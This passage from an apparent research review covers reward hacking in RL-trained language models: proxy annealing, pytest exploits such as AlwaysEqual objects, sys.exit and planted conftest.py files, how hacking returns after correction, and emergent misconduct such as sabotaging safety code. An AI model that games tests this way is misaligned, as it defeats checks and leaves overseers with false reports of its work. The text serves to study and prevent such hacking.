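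A policy that games a proxy also has control over its reward, even though the proxy rewards the wrong thing. If Schulz's result carries over, a proxy phase could help a policy learn faster from the next reward. However, the later training used exact gradients over four possible sequences, so the copies never had to discover the rewarded behaviour by sampling it.

### What to expect after the proxy is gone

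None of these experiments trained a policy to game a proxy and then removed the proxy, so they don't test any prediction about annealing. For an on-policy run of a few hundred updates, the evidence suggests that any lag is more likely to come from weak or rare training signals than from a general loss of the ability to learn. If so, gaming should last longest on tasks the model found hard before the proxy phase.

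Suppose the proxy phase lowers the log-odds of an honest, correct attempt by 3 on every task. If the original model produced such attempts half the time on a task, the rate falls to 4.7%, and 32% of groups of eight attempts still contain at least one. If the original rate was 5%, it falls to 0.26%, and only 2% of groups contain one, about one-fifteenth as many as on the easier task.

An experimenter could test this by sorting tasks by the original model's success rate and measuring how long gaming takes to halve in each set. If gaming fades just as slowly on easy tasks, where honest successes are common and earn clearly more reward, then a shortage of honest successes can't explain why it persists. Repeating the test with each batch used once in one run and ten times in another would show whether reusing data prolongs gaming, as the DPO experiment suggests. The evidence on model size doesn't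 support a firm prediction, since a larger model may adapt more easily but may also learn to game the proxy more thoroughly.

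## What happened when the proxy weight was decayed during training?

The film-trailer experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which included outcome-only, fixed-λ and decayed-λ runs, comes closest to a test of annealing. Its results give more information about the final policies than about how they changed during training.

### The editing tasks and their two judges

The policy was Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. It worked on four kinds of task: choosing the clips for a stretch of trailer (Content Selection), putting shuffled clips in order (Narrative Sequencing), trimming each clip (Rough Cut), and finishing the sound and transitions (Fine Cut). There were 716 training tasks from 43 films and 81 validation tasks from six other films. Each attempt could last up to 100 turns, and the policy could make several tool calls per turn, such as to extract frames or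 measure loudness. An attempt scored zero if the policy left no valid file at the end.

The terminal reward ranges from 0 to 1. A program scores the first two kinds of task against the released trailer, and another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges most or all of the other two. The proxy reward comes from a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scores each turn three times as −1, 0 or +1 so that the scores can be averaged. A turn earns +1 for new information relevant to the task or a real advance in the edit, 0 for routine file operations, and −1 for errors or persistent repetition.

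The rule against repetition is deliberately narrow. It applies only if the policy runs the same shell command and gets the same output in three consecutive turns, and there is evidence that the work was redundant. It would not apply to a policy that looks at slightly different frames each time.

The proxy may also discourage finishing, because the method compares each turn's score with the scores of other attempts at the same turn number. Suppose four attempts reach turn 30. Three inspect another frame and score +1, while the fourth writes its answer to a file and scores 0, because a valid file alone earns no credit. Subtracting the mean of 0.75 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives inspecting a process advantage of +0.5 and writing the answer one of −1.5. At λ = 0.5, the proxy lowers the answer-writing turn's total advantage by 0.75, so training discourages that turn unless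 the attempt's outcome advantage is above 0.75.

This example is invented, but it fits what happened when λ stayed at 0.5. Late in training, the policy kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before delivering a result.

### How much of the excess remained

In the decayed run, λ fell from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. The table gives averages over four attempts at each validation task. "Truncated" means that an attempt hit a limit on turns, context or output. The last column, which is calculated here from the published averages, is

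share kept = (decayed − outcome only) / (fixed − outcome only)

| Measure | Untrained | Outcome only | λ fixed | λ decayed | Share of excess kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 | – |
| Tool calls | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 | 42% |
| Truncated attempts | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% | 13% |
| Turns | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 | 32% |
| Images seen | 32.2 | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 | 77% |
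| Characters of reasoning per turn | 644 | 618 | 761 | 1,035 | 292% |

With the proxy weight fixed, the policy scored 0.482 on Content Selection, well below the untrained model's 0.657 and about what it would have got by selecting every clip (0.478). The run with a decayed weight avoided most of this drop and had the best overall score, but it still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the run that never had a proxy. About 20 of its 324 attempts were truncated, compared with one in the run without a proxy.

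The last column is not a reliable measure of how much of the habit survived annealing, as the row on reasoning shows. The decayed policy reasons at much greater length than the fixed one, although the process judge never saw the reasoning text. Either the later updates lengthened the reasoning, or the fixed run once had more of it and lost it. In both cases, the fixed policy at update 50 is a poor stand-in for the decayed policy before its proxy was annealed away.

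### Did the policy unlearn anything?

Zhao and colleagues started the decayed run from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20, so the two runs share their first 20 updates. The comparison therefore shows that decaying λ led to less gaming than keeping it fixed. The amount of gaming is missing for update 20, where the runs split, and for update 30, when λ reached zero. The published curves show turns, outcome reward and text length for each update, but not tool calls or truncation.

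The timing suggests that much of the gaming had not yet developed when the proxy weight was decayed. The decay ran from update 20 to update 30, a window chosen based on the fixed run's curves, and outcome reward in the fixed run began to fall only after update 30. From then on, only the fixed policy trained at full proxy weight, for 20 more updates. A large part of the difference at update 50 could therefore be gaming that the decayed policy never learned.

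A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion. λ summed over all updates is 25 for the fixed run. For the decayed run it is about 11 (10 from the first 20 updates and about 1 from the decay), or 44% of the fixed run's total. If the excess in tool calls had grown in proportion to this sum and never shrunk, the decayed policy would have ended with 44% of the fixed run's excess. The measured figure is 42%. The match may well be a coincidence, since habits rarely grow in a straight line, but it means the 42% is not evidence of unlearning.

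Unlearning isn't needed to explain the lower truncation figure either. When the average attempt lengthens from 45 turns to 57, few attempts reach the 100-turn limit, but many do when the average is 82. Truncation would therefore rise steeply at the end of the fixed run even if the underlying habit grew steadily.

Still, truncation is a kind of gaming that a terminal reward should remove quickly. If 10% of attempts at every task run out of budget, 57% of groups of eight contain both truncated and completed attempts. When the completed ones score better, the policy gets a clear signal to finish. Extra tool calls that fit within the budget produce no such signal.

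The number of tool calls per turn fits this reading. It is 1.16 in the outcome-only run, 2.01 with λ fixed and 1.75 with λ decayed. The decayed policy therefore keeps 69% of the fixed-λ policy's excess over the outcome-only run in calls per turn, but only 32% of its excess in turns. The turn limit makes long attempts risky, and packing more calls into one turn avoids that risk, although the results of extra calls still use up limited context. Leftover gaming that carries no penalty would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of careful inspection that helps the edit.

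### Where the extra turns pay

The results for each kind of task help to tell residue from useful work.

| Task | Turns: untrained | Outcome only | λ fixed | λ decayed | Score: outcome only | λ fixed | λ decayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 22.3 | 34.8 | 70.4 | 31.6 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 15.3 | 32.3 | 84.6 | 52.5 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 21.8 | 37.7 | 85.1 | 54.3 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
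| Fine Cut | 87.2 | 65.4 | 84.9 | 75.7 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |

(The 0.46 is worked out from the overall score and the other three.)

On Content Selection, the excess turns disappear, and the decayed policy takes slightly fewer turns than the outcome-only policy. On Fine Cut, it takes ten more turns than the outcome-only policy but scores much better (0.293 against 0.201), so the extra turns may well help. The proxy can't have taught the policy to take so many turns on Fine Cut, because the untrained model already took 87. Outcome-only training reduced that number, perhaps by removing steps that would have helped.

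If reward gaming persisted after the decay, it most likely did so on Rough Cut, where the decayed policy takes 44% more turns than the outcome-only policy and scores slightly lower. On Narrative Sequencing, the decayed policy also takes many more turns, but it scores 0.052 higher than the outcome-only policy.

To test whether the extra inspections in Rough Cut helped with the task or were just left over from the proxy reward, an experimenter would have to block some of them and let the policy complete the task without the information. If the scores didn't drop, the inspections were left over. Deleting them from finished attempts wouldn't be enough, because the final file would stay the same and the inspections may have influenced it.

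The decayed policy's attempts may also have still been getting shorter when training stopped. It averaged 60.7 turns on training tasks over updates 41 to 50 and 56.9 on the validation tasks at the end, while the other two policies took slightly more turns in validation than in those last ten updates. However, the gap is small, and the training and validation tasks use different films.

These results come from one training run per method. The four attempts at each task reduce the noise in evaluating a finished policy, but they don't measure how much a second training run would have differed. A gap of 0.008 on Rough Cut, or even 17 turns, might not reappear. The missing measurements would take much less compute than more training runs. The training set-up saved a checkpoint every two updates, so if those from updates 20 and 30 still exist, running them on the same 81 tasks would show how much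 gaming there was to unlearn.

### Cities that ran out of fuel

In older work on a strategy game called Lux, the reward changed in steps. Two teams collect fuel and build cities, and the team with more city tiles at the end wins. Tiles that run out of fuel at night disappear. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Collective Intelligence from Massive-Agent Cooperation and Competition*, trained one network with PPO to control all the units of a team, using three rewards in turn:

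- a dense reward for gaining workers, city tiles, research points and fuel
- a reward at the end of the game, equal to the square root of the difference in city tiles, positive for the winner and negative for the loser
- a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss

Early in training, workers built more tiles than they could keep supplied, and large cities collapsed. Chen and colleagues attribute this to poor coordination between units. But the first reward gave credit for new tiles, so overbuilding may also have been a form of gaming.

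They then compared training sequences by how often the policy beat the winning entry from a public Lux competition:

| Rewards used | Approximate win rate |
|---|---|
| Win or lose only | 0% |
| Dense only | 50% |
| Dense, then win or lose | 70% |
| Dense, then tile difference | 85% |
| All three | above 90% |

The dense phase clearly didn't lock the policy into its early style of play, because every change of reward raised the win rate. Win rates can't show why the result was lower when training switched directly from the dense reward to the win-or-lose reward. Old habits may have faded more slowly under the sparser reward, or a win or loss alone may give the policy too little information to learn from.

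The closest measure of gaming is the share of a team's peak number of tiles that remains at the end of a game. This survival ratio rose over training, as expected if the policy stopped overbuilding. However, the policy also learned to save its resources and build as many tiles as possible just before the end, which raises the ratio by itself. There is also no survival curve for a policy that kept the dense reward throughout training, so the change of reward may not have caused the increase.

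### Proxies that leave little to unlearn

Some curricula reduce the opportunity for gaming at the start. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Outside the Policy*, trained language models on mathematics and, for some attempts, put a worked example in the prompt. In one variant, a correct attempt of this kind earned the reward

R = 1 + (1 − t/T)

where t is the current update and T the last one. The bonus doubles the reward at the start and then fades in a straight line. Wrong attempts never get it, and the policy doesn't choose which of its attempts come with an example, so it has little to exploit. The bonus also reaches zero only when training ends. No stretch of training without it follows, and so there is no period in which a leftover habit could fade.

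Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *ROI-Constrained Bidding via Curriculum-Guided Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, studied online advertising, where an advertiser wants as much value as possible for a required return on its spending. The reward depends on the whole bidding period because that return is known only at the end, so they trained the bidding policy on a series of proxy problems with immediate rewards. They claim that this curriculum speeds up convergence, improves performance and guarantees optimality. Even so, the policy could have learned bad habits during training and later dropped them.

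### Robots that learned the task first

Two studies of robot control reverse the usual order. They start with the reward for the task and later add terms for desirable behaviour, such as smooth movement or low effort. These added terms are easy to game: a robot that stands still moves very smoothly. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, write the full reward as

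r = (1 − w) × r_task + w × r_behaviour

and keep w at zero until the robot's progress on the task levels off. Then they raise w to its target.

This tests prevention more than unlearning, because the first phase gives no reward for standing still. It worked well at moderate weights. On four simulated manipulation tasks with a target of w = 0.25, average success was 97.6%, compared with 62.1% when training used the full reward from the start. Success rates are reported separately from total reward, so a policy that earned smoothness reward without doing the task would be visible as a low success rate.

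The failures are more relevant to annealing. At w = 0.75, success on the same tasks fell close to zero with or without the curriculum. The curriculum policies had presumably learned the tasks in the first phase, so the new reward erased that skill. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method. In some environments, that version also made a successful first-phase policy worse in the second phase.

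A network can thus lose behaviour it learned in a first phase once the reward favours something else strongly enough. Here the lost behaviour was useful, but the same mechanism could remove unwanted behaviour. Change was easier for these robots because they received a reward at every step and the algorithms kept some randomness in their actions. A language model that gets one score at the end of a long attempt has much less feedback to learn from.

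### Why stored rewards need new labels

Both robot studies use off-policy algorithms, so their replay buffers still hold experience from the first phase when the reward changes. The stored situations and actions remain valid because the physics hasn't changed, but the outdated rewards could distort the value network's estimates for a long time.

Suppose a buffer holds the last million steps, as in the 2024 experiments. A gamed action used to earn 0.5 per step from the proxy and now earns nothing, while an honest action earns 0.3 throughout. After 250,000 new steps, three-quarters of the buffer is still old, so the gamed action's average recorded reward is 0.375, which is higher than the honest action's. It falls below 0.3 only after 400,000 new steps. This assumes that the gamed action is equally common in old and new data. If the policy is already using it less, old records make up more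 of its average, and the average takes longer to fall below 0.3.

The solution is to store the parts of the reward separately. Freitag and colleagues keep r_task and r_behaviour for each step and combine them with the current w whenever the algorithm draws that step for training. For an annealed proxy, the buffer would hold the terminal and proxy rewards, and the algorithm would apply the current λ. At λ = 0, the old gamed steps become useful training data for the value network, because they contain many examples of gaming that earns nothing.

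Relabelling doesn't correct the value network immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 at every step has a value of 50. After the change that value should be zero, but bootstrapped targets take many updates to bring the old estimates down.

Neither study measured what happens if the old labels stay in place. Instead, they tested emptying the buffer and resetting the networks at the switch between phases. In the 2024 study, emptying the buffer made little difference, while resetting the networks clearly reduced performance on the three tasks tested. In the 2026 study, which used two tasks and two runs of each method, policies with reset networks recovered after a short unstable period. This may be because the later method phased in the full reward over 200,000 steps, which gave a reset network time to relearn the task while w was still small, whereas the earlier method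 switched to the full reward at once. The 2024 result favors keeping the trained weights, but if a policy has learned to game the reward, those weights carry over the gaming along with the useful behavior.

Even without a replay buffer, GRPO can have a small version of this problem if the system generates new attempts while it updates the policy. In the film-editing runs, an attempt could be one update old by the time the optimizer used it. Zhao and colleagues set λ by the update that uses the attempt, so an attempt begun at update 20 and used at update 21 has its process scores weighted at 0.36 instead of the 0.5 that applied at update 20.

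## What remains after a learned hack meets the correct reward?

When a proxy reward fades out early in training, it's hard to tell how much gaming the policy unlearned and how much it never learned. An abrupt switch to the correct reward avoids this problem if the experimenter measures the gaming at the moment of the switch. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used this method on a language model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. They then restored the flawed reward and timed how quickly the cheating returned.

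### Three ways to pass without solving the task

The policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter model for writing code. Beigi and colleagues trained it with GRPO on about 3,200 competition programming problems. It saw each problem statement but not the tests. Its reward was the share of tests its program passed in an incomplete test suite, run with pytest, a common tool for testing Python code. The suite left three exploits open:

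- The program returns an object that claims to be equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected answer succeeds. Beigi and colleagues call this AlwaysEqual.
- The program calls sys.exit, which can end the run before the tool records a failure.
- The program writes a file called conftest.py, which pytest loads automatically and which can change the reported results.

The correct reward, *gold*, is the share of tests passed in a complete suite. An attempt counts as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on gold, so an honest attempt that is wrong but passes the incomplete tests also counts.

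Under the proxy, the pass rate on the gold suite peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and later fell to 0.12. Hacking became *sustained* at about step 164, meaning that it occurred in at least 25% of attempts in two consecutive evaluations. It levelled off near 65%.

The set-up differs from annealing in that the flawed reward scored the finished program rather than adding a bonus for intermediate steps, and it was the only reward until the abrupt switch to the gold reward.

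### What the probe measures

To find out what the policy had learned, Beigi and colleagues showed it a fixed set of known hacks. For each one, they asked whether the program solved the task, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and how it could pass the tests while failing the task. Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of hacks for which all three answers scored at least 4. Human annotators agreed with the graders on 92% of a sample.

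The score was about 0.15 for an honest policy and reached about 0.77 late in training. It passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before hacking became sustained.

Beigi and colleagues also found directions in the model's internal activations that predict the graded answers. But they tracked the question-based score through the change of reward, and that score measures what the policy can explain when asked.

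### From the proxy to gold and back

At about step 180, the hack rate was 0.40 and the probe score was 0.74. Beigi and colleagues copied the policy and trained each copy under a different reward, without telling it that the reward had changed.

| Reward after step 180 | Hack rate | Final probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Original proxy | near 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Gold | 0.06 within 20 steps, then 0.03 | 0.71 |
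| Proxy with one exploit left open | 0.49 to 0.61 through that exploit after 60 steps | – |
| Proxy with all three exploits blocked | – | 0.73 |
| Random number from 0 to 1 | 0.04 to 0.07 | about 0.15 |

Hacking fell quickly under the gold reward, as the earlier calculations predict when honest attempts are common and clearly earn more reward. If the policy hacks 40% of the time on every task, 98% of groups of eight contain both hacks and other attempts. Solutions that pass both suites recovered to nearly half of all attempts, so hacking persisted only briefly and the policy did not get locked into it. At 95% hacking, though, only 34% of groups would contain anything except hacks, and this experiment doesn't show how fast such a policy would recover.

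In a further run, Beigi and colleagues trained on the gold reward for 80 steps and then restored the original proxy. The hack rate rose from 0.03 to the sustained threshold in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps from the start of training. They conclude that training on the gold reward suppresses use of the exploits without removing what the policy learned about them.

They describe the 164 steps as an average over runs but don't give the number of seeds or error bars for either figure. They also don't report a control run in which a policy that had never hacked was given the proxy reward after equally long training. Chance and training details could therefore affect the figures. *SimHack* (2026) reports that sampling more attempts per task can make hacking start earlier, and that hacking also started earlier when training went from easy to hard problems.

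No one seems to have published an independent replication of the re-exposure test. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) supports the more limited claim that corrected feedback can reverse a trend of rising reward and falling correctness in a language model.

### When only some exploits stop paying

In three of the copies, Beigi and colleagues blocked two exploits and left the third open. Hacking shifted to whichever exploit was still rewarded, and that exploit made up 85% to 91% of all hacks after 60 steps. The policy's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did.

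Beigi and colleagues read this as evidence of a general strategy that adapts to the evaluator. If the policy already used all three exploits occasionally at step 180, a simpler explanation would be that training reinforced the one that still earned reward and discouraged the others. It would be stronger evidence of a general strategy if the policy found an exploit it had never used.

Closing known loopholes one at a time is risky. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, penalized one exploit in an arithmetic task until it disappeared, but the policy then learned to use another in about 26% of attempts.

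With all three exploits blocked, the probe score fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. The policy can evidently still explain the exploits after they stop earning reward.

### How fast was the return?

The counts of 164 and 22 start at different points, so their ratio doesn't establish that the policy relearned hacking 7.5 times as fast as it first learned it. The first count includes the time the policy needed to discover the exploits, while the second starts with a policy that already had a hack rate of 3%.

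A fairer comparison would count steps from a 3% hack rate in both runs. In the original run, the hack rate rose from about 25% at step 164 to 40% at step 180. A straight line through these points puts it at 3% about 23 steps before sustained onset. A logistic curve, which starts more slowly, puts it at 3% about 55 steps before. The re-exposed policy took 22 steps. By this rough estimate, relearning was between 1 and 2.5 times as fast as the original rise.

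Another result points towards the lower end. Among checkpoints from before sustained hacking began, those with a hack rate below 5% but a high probe score reached an average hack rate of 37% within 20 steps. Their hack rate rose at least as quickly as the re-exposed policy's, although they had never learned to hack and then been corrected. So the gold phase may have returned the policy to roughly where it was just before sustained hacking began, rather than to where it started.

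Fast relearning also doesn't require a separate stored strategy. In the two-action model, a policy that starts at 0.4% hacking takes 7.5 times as long to reach 25% as one that starts at 3%. Nothing in that model carries over from earlier training except the current probability of each action.

This argument assumes that the remaining 3% were real exploits. If they were genuine attempts that happened to pass the incomplete test suite, the policy had almost stopped using exploits, and a return to them within 22 steps would be much stronger evidence that something else survived. Counting the remaining hacks by type would settle this.

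Eighty steps may have been too few to remove the habit. If the hacking rate in the two-action model falls at the observed pace, from 40% to 6% in the first 20 steps, it reaches 3% after 39 steps and 1.4% after 80, but 0.4% only after about 266, because the push against hacking weakens as hacks become rare. A single re-exposure after 80 steps can't distinguish a habit that is fading slowly from one that has stopped fading.

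### Knowing an exploit and being inclined to use it

The steady probe score is weaker evidence for a surviving strategy than it appears. The gold reward favors programs that solve the task. It doesn't score answers to questions about other programs, so it doesn't directly train the policy to forget how the exploits work. Some of that knowledge may be useful under the gold reward, since a policy that recognizes a wrong program can avoid submitting it.

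The policy's reasoning about the known hacks supports this reading. Between steps 40 and 200, the share of its reasoning that defended them as correct solutions fell from 82% to 14%, while the share that acknowledged they were wrong rose from 11% to 74%. So at least part of the rise in the probe score reflects better judgement of programs.

In other models, too, greater knowledge of the hack did not always mean greater use of it. After training on the hackable proxy, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a probe score of 0.82 and a hack rate of 0.48, whereas the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower probe score, 0.78, but a higher hack rate, 0.65. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a trained model still identified such exploits as reward hacks but claimed it was using them to prevent reward hacking.

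The activation experiments give the best evidence that the probe captures representations that affect the model's behavior. When Beigi and colleagues removed all three directions from the model's activations, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without an evaluator barely changed (0.61 to 0.59). The removal also made the policy submit fewer partly correct programs and more ordinary failures, and they don't regard it as a clean fix. The result shows that these representations contribute to hacking while the proxy rewards it. Testing whether they also cause hacking to return after gold training would require removing them from the gold-trained policy before re-exposure.

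Of these rewards, only the random one brought the probe score back to its baseline. Beigi and colleagues infer that coherent rewards preserve the capability and incoherent ones let it decay. But training on noise may also make a model worse at explaining any program. Testing the same policy on unrelated questions about code would check for this.

### Would any reinforcement learning have had this effect?

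When the proxy reward returned, the policy had already trained for about 260 steps, so some of its speed could come from general practice at earning rewards for code. In the two-button game described earlier, Schulz tested several new targets, including two answer sequences that the first phase had never rewarded. On these, the copies that had controlled their rewards started behind their twins but overtook them by the fourth update. Reinforcement learning can therefore speed up later learning even when the new target differs from the old habit, though the models and the game were very small.

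Standard training on code doesn't usually seem to produce much hacking by itself. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared standard coding training with training that rewards hacks in two models, using tasks with conflicting tests. On one benchmark, the models hacked in 0.5% and 6.4% of attempts after standard training, and in 52% and 13% after training that rewarded hacks. On the other benchmark, standard training reduced hacking in both models. These hack rates were measured straight after training, so they don't show how quickly a model with standard training would start to hack once hacks were rewarded.

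The base model's behavior also matters. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates hacks or mostly inherits them. A preregistered comparison suggests that the base model already wrote the wrong programs that appeared after training, but in other studies training amplified even a trace of hacking. Complete unlearning should return the policy to the base model's rate of using an exploit, which may be above zero.

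When hacking returns, the policy may have found a new hack rather than resumed an old one. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a policy could earn reward by rewriting the tests for its code. It often tried this during the first ten steps, but its own programs failed the rewritten tests, so it turned to honest attempts. After about step 25 it went back to rewriting tests, with a different method that worked, although the reward had not changed. It would therefore help to know whether Beigi and colleagues' re-exposed policy returned to the same exploits in the same proportions.

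### Suppressed or erased?

The idea that training hides an ability instead of removing it predates this experiment. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing capabilities. Further training on a related task can revive a wrapped capability in a few gradient steps.

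Research on *machine unlearning*, which tries to make a model forget particular data, has tested this more directly. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a memorized secret came back after one to three steps of training on it, regardless of how the model had been edited. A probe could read the secret perfectly throughout. Fifty steps of training on background text from the same domain did not bring it back. A similar test for gaming would be to train the corrected policy on ordinary programming tasks and check whether exploits return without being rewarded.

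Relearning is not always fast. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned a class of images with generators retrained without that class. After 50 updates on a few examples of the forgotten class, the unlearned models generated that class less often than the retrained models did on handwritten digits, but more often on photographs of faces. Judging whether either speed was unusual requires the comparison with retrained models.

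*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) tested the diagnostic methods on models whose contents were known. Two small language models learned the birthplaces of invented people, and some copies then unlearned a subset of these facts. Kaleem froze the lower layers of these copies during unlearning, so the information was certain to remain there. Other models had never learned that subset.

Kaleem scored how well each diagnostic told the two kinds of model apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' answers scored 0.51 to 0.58. Linear probes (which read information from the model's activations), tests of relearning speed, and a method that reads predictions from the middle layers scored between 0.65 and 1.00. But the diagnostics disagreed on models from two standard unlearning methods. The probes found hardly more information in these models than in a never-taught model, yet these models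 relearned the facts much faster than the never-taught model did.

A hack rate of 3% doesn't show that the hack has been erased, and neither would a falling probe score. How quickly a policy relearns the hack can reveal traces of it, but only in comparison with a policy that never learned to hack. Forgetting a fact is an imperfect analogy for forgetting an exploit, because a model that programs well may work out the exploit again.

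Kaleem's least demanding test might carry over to reward gaming, but with the difference in the opposite direction. Every unlearned model gave the forgotten answer a much lower probability than a never-taught model did, because the unlearning method had pushed it down. Gold training lowers a hack's probability only when the policy samples one, so the decline should stop well before it reaches the level of a policy that never hacked, leaving exploits more probable. An experimenter could check this by comparing the probabilities that the two policies assign to known exploit programs, without waiting for either to produce one.

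### Controls that would separate the explanations

Beigi and colleagues showed that the gold reward quickly suppressed the use of the exploits and that the policy could still explain them. It is unclear from their results whether the policy also remained inclined to use them. Additional runs could help answer this if each ended by training on the same hackable proxy and counting the steps until hacking was sustained.

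| Policy exposed to the hackable proxy | What the run would test |
|---|---|
| Trained for 260 steps on gold only | If it also starts hacking within about 22 steps, general training on code explains the speed. |
| Original policy, copied when its hack rate first reached 3% | If it is equally fast, the current hack rate is enough to explain the return. |
| Random-reward copy, with its probe score back at baseline | If it is equally fast, the knowledge measured by the probe is not needed. |
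| Trained on gold for 20, 80 or 320 steps after the switch | If the return takes longer after more gold training, the habit is still fading. |
| Trained on gold after the switch, then offered only an unfamiliar exploit | If it learns this as quickly as an old exploit, the advantage is a general skill. |

The gold-only control is the most important because its policy was trained on programming for just as long but was never rewarded for hacking. Every run needs to be repeated with several seeds and the same order of tasks. Beigi and colleagues also trained with a hardened evaluator, so exposing a policy from one of those runs to the hackable proxy might be an easy first step.

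## Does gaming learned from a proxy spread to other tasks and outlast its reward?

A language model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that reinforces gaming in one task can change its behaviour in others. A study could show that this spillover happens without showing that it persists after the designer corrects the reward that caused the gaming.

### From an arithmetic game to programming problems

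In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheating at an arithmetic game carries over to ordinary programming. In the game, a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes the expression in one file, and a second file holds the test. The model can edit both files, so it can cheat by changing the target or by making the test always pass. The training reward is 1 if the test passes, while a hidden score measures whether the expression solves the original problem.

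Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated, then trained them with GRPO. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its answers. They gave three of the trained models problems from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Another language model flagged solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. The table gives the share of flagged solutions among those that passed the visible tests.

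| Model | Earlier rate | After GRPO on the arithmetic game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% (untrained) | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% (untrained) | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after fine-tuning) | 17% |

Part of the increase could come from lost programming skill, because the share of cheats among passing solutions rises when fewer honest solutions pass. But lost skill could explain the whole increase only if the loss were drastic. If a model starts with 60 honest passes and 2.5 cheats per 100 attempts, its honest passes would have to fall below 4 for the same 2.5 cheats to make up 41% of passing solutions.

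The cheating also took a different form on HumanEval, where the models mostly wrote the expected outputs into their programs. In the game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had overridden the test. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models generalized a disposition to exploit the reward, not a particular technique. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes further and argues that a model can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this strategy then transfers. However, the game and HumanEval both involve Python files and visible tests, so the result doesn't show how widely the disposition transfers.

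### Why model families differ

How much gaming spreads to other tasks depends heavily on the model. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The group fine-tuned models for ten passes on 371 examples covering 13 of the types, then tested them on the other 13.

| Model after fine-tuning | Exploits found when asked to hack | Exploits used when not asked |
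|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | below 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |

The two models could find unfamiliar exploits about equally well, but only GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, often used them unprompted. Testing the models by telling them to hack would not have revealed this difference.

The models in this comparison learned from written examples, not from a reward. EleutherAI had first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed. EleutherAI speculates that Qwen 3's tendency to hack changes slowly under both kinds of training.

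The HumanEval results show that Qwen models still aren't safe in general, and GPT-OSS models don't always learn to use exploits faster. When the UK AI Security Institute taught models about exploits through synthetic documents, neither GPT-OSS model learned to use the exploits in later reinforcement learning, but both Olmo 3 models did. A ranking of model families from one experiment may therefore reverse when models learn about exploits in a different way.

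### Does hacking lead to wider misconduct?

A stronger claim is that a model that learns to hack also starts to deceive people or sabotage their work. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces broader misconduct. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reported it in Anthropic's Claude models. According to Khalifa and colleagues, models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) also found broader misconduct after training on hacks, but Khalifa and colleagues point out that most of its training examples were hacks chosen for that purpose.

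*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeats the experiment with public models, because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training environments. The researchers, working at the UK AI Security Institute, trained two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three exploits. In one version, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits, which the prompt didn't mention.

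Hacking was consistent across most runs, but wider misconduct varied. The table's overall score matches a plain average of six evaluations, so the last column can be calculated. The Frame Colleague evaluation had the highest rates.

| Run | Overall misconduct | Frame Colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
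| Olmo 32B, documents, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt, no KL penalty | 6.4% | 27% | 2.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt, no KL penalty | 4.1% | 4% | 4.1% |

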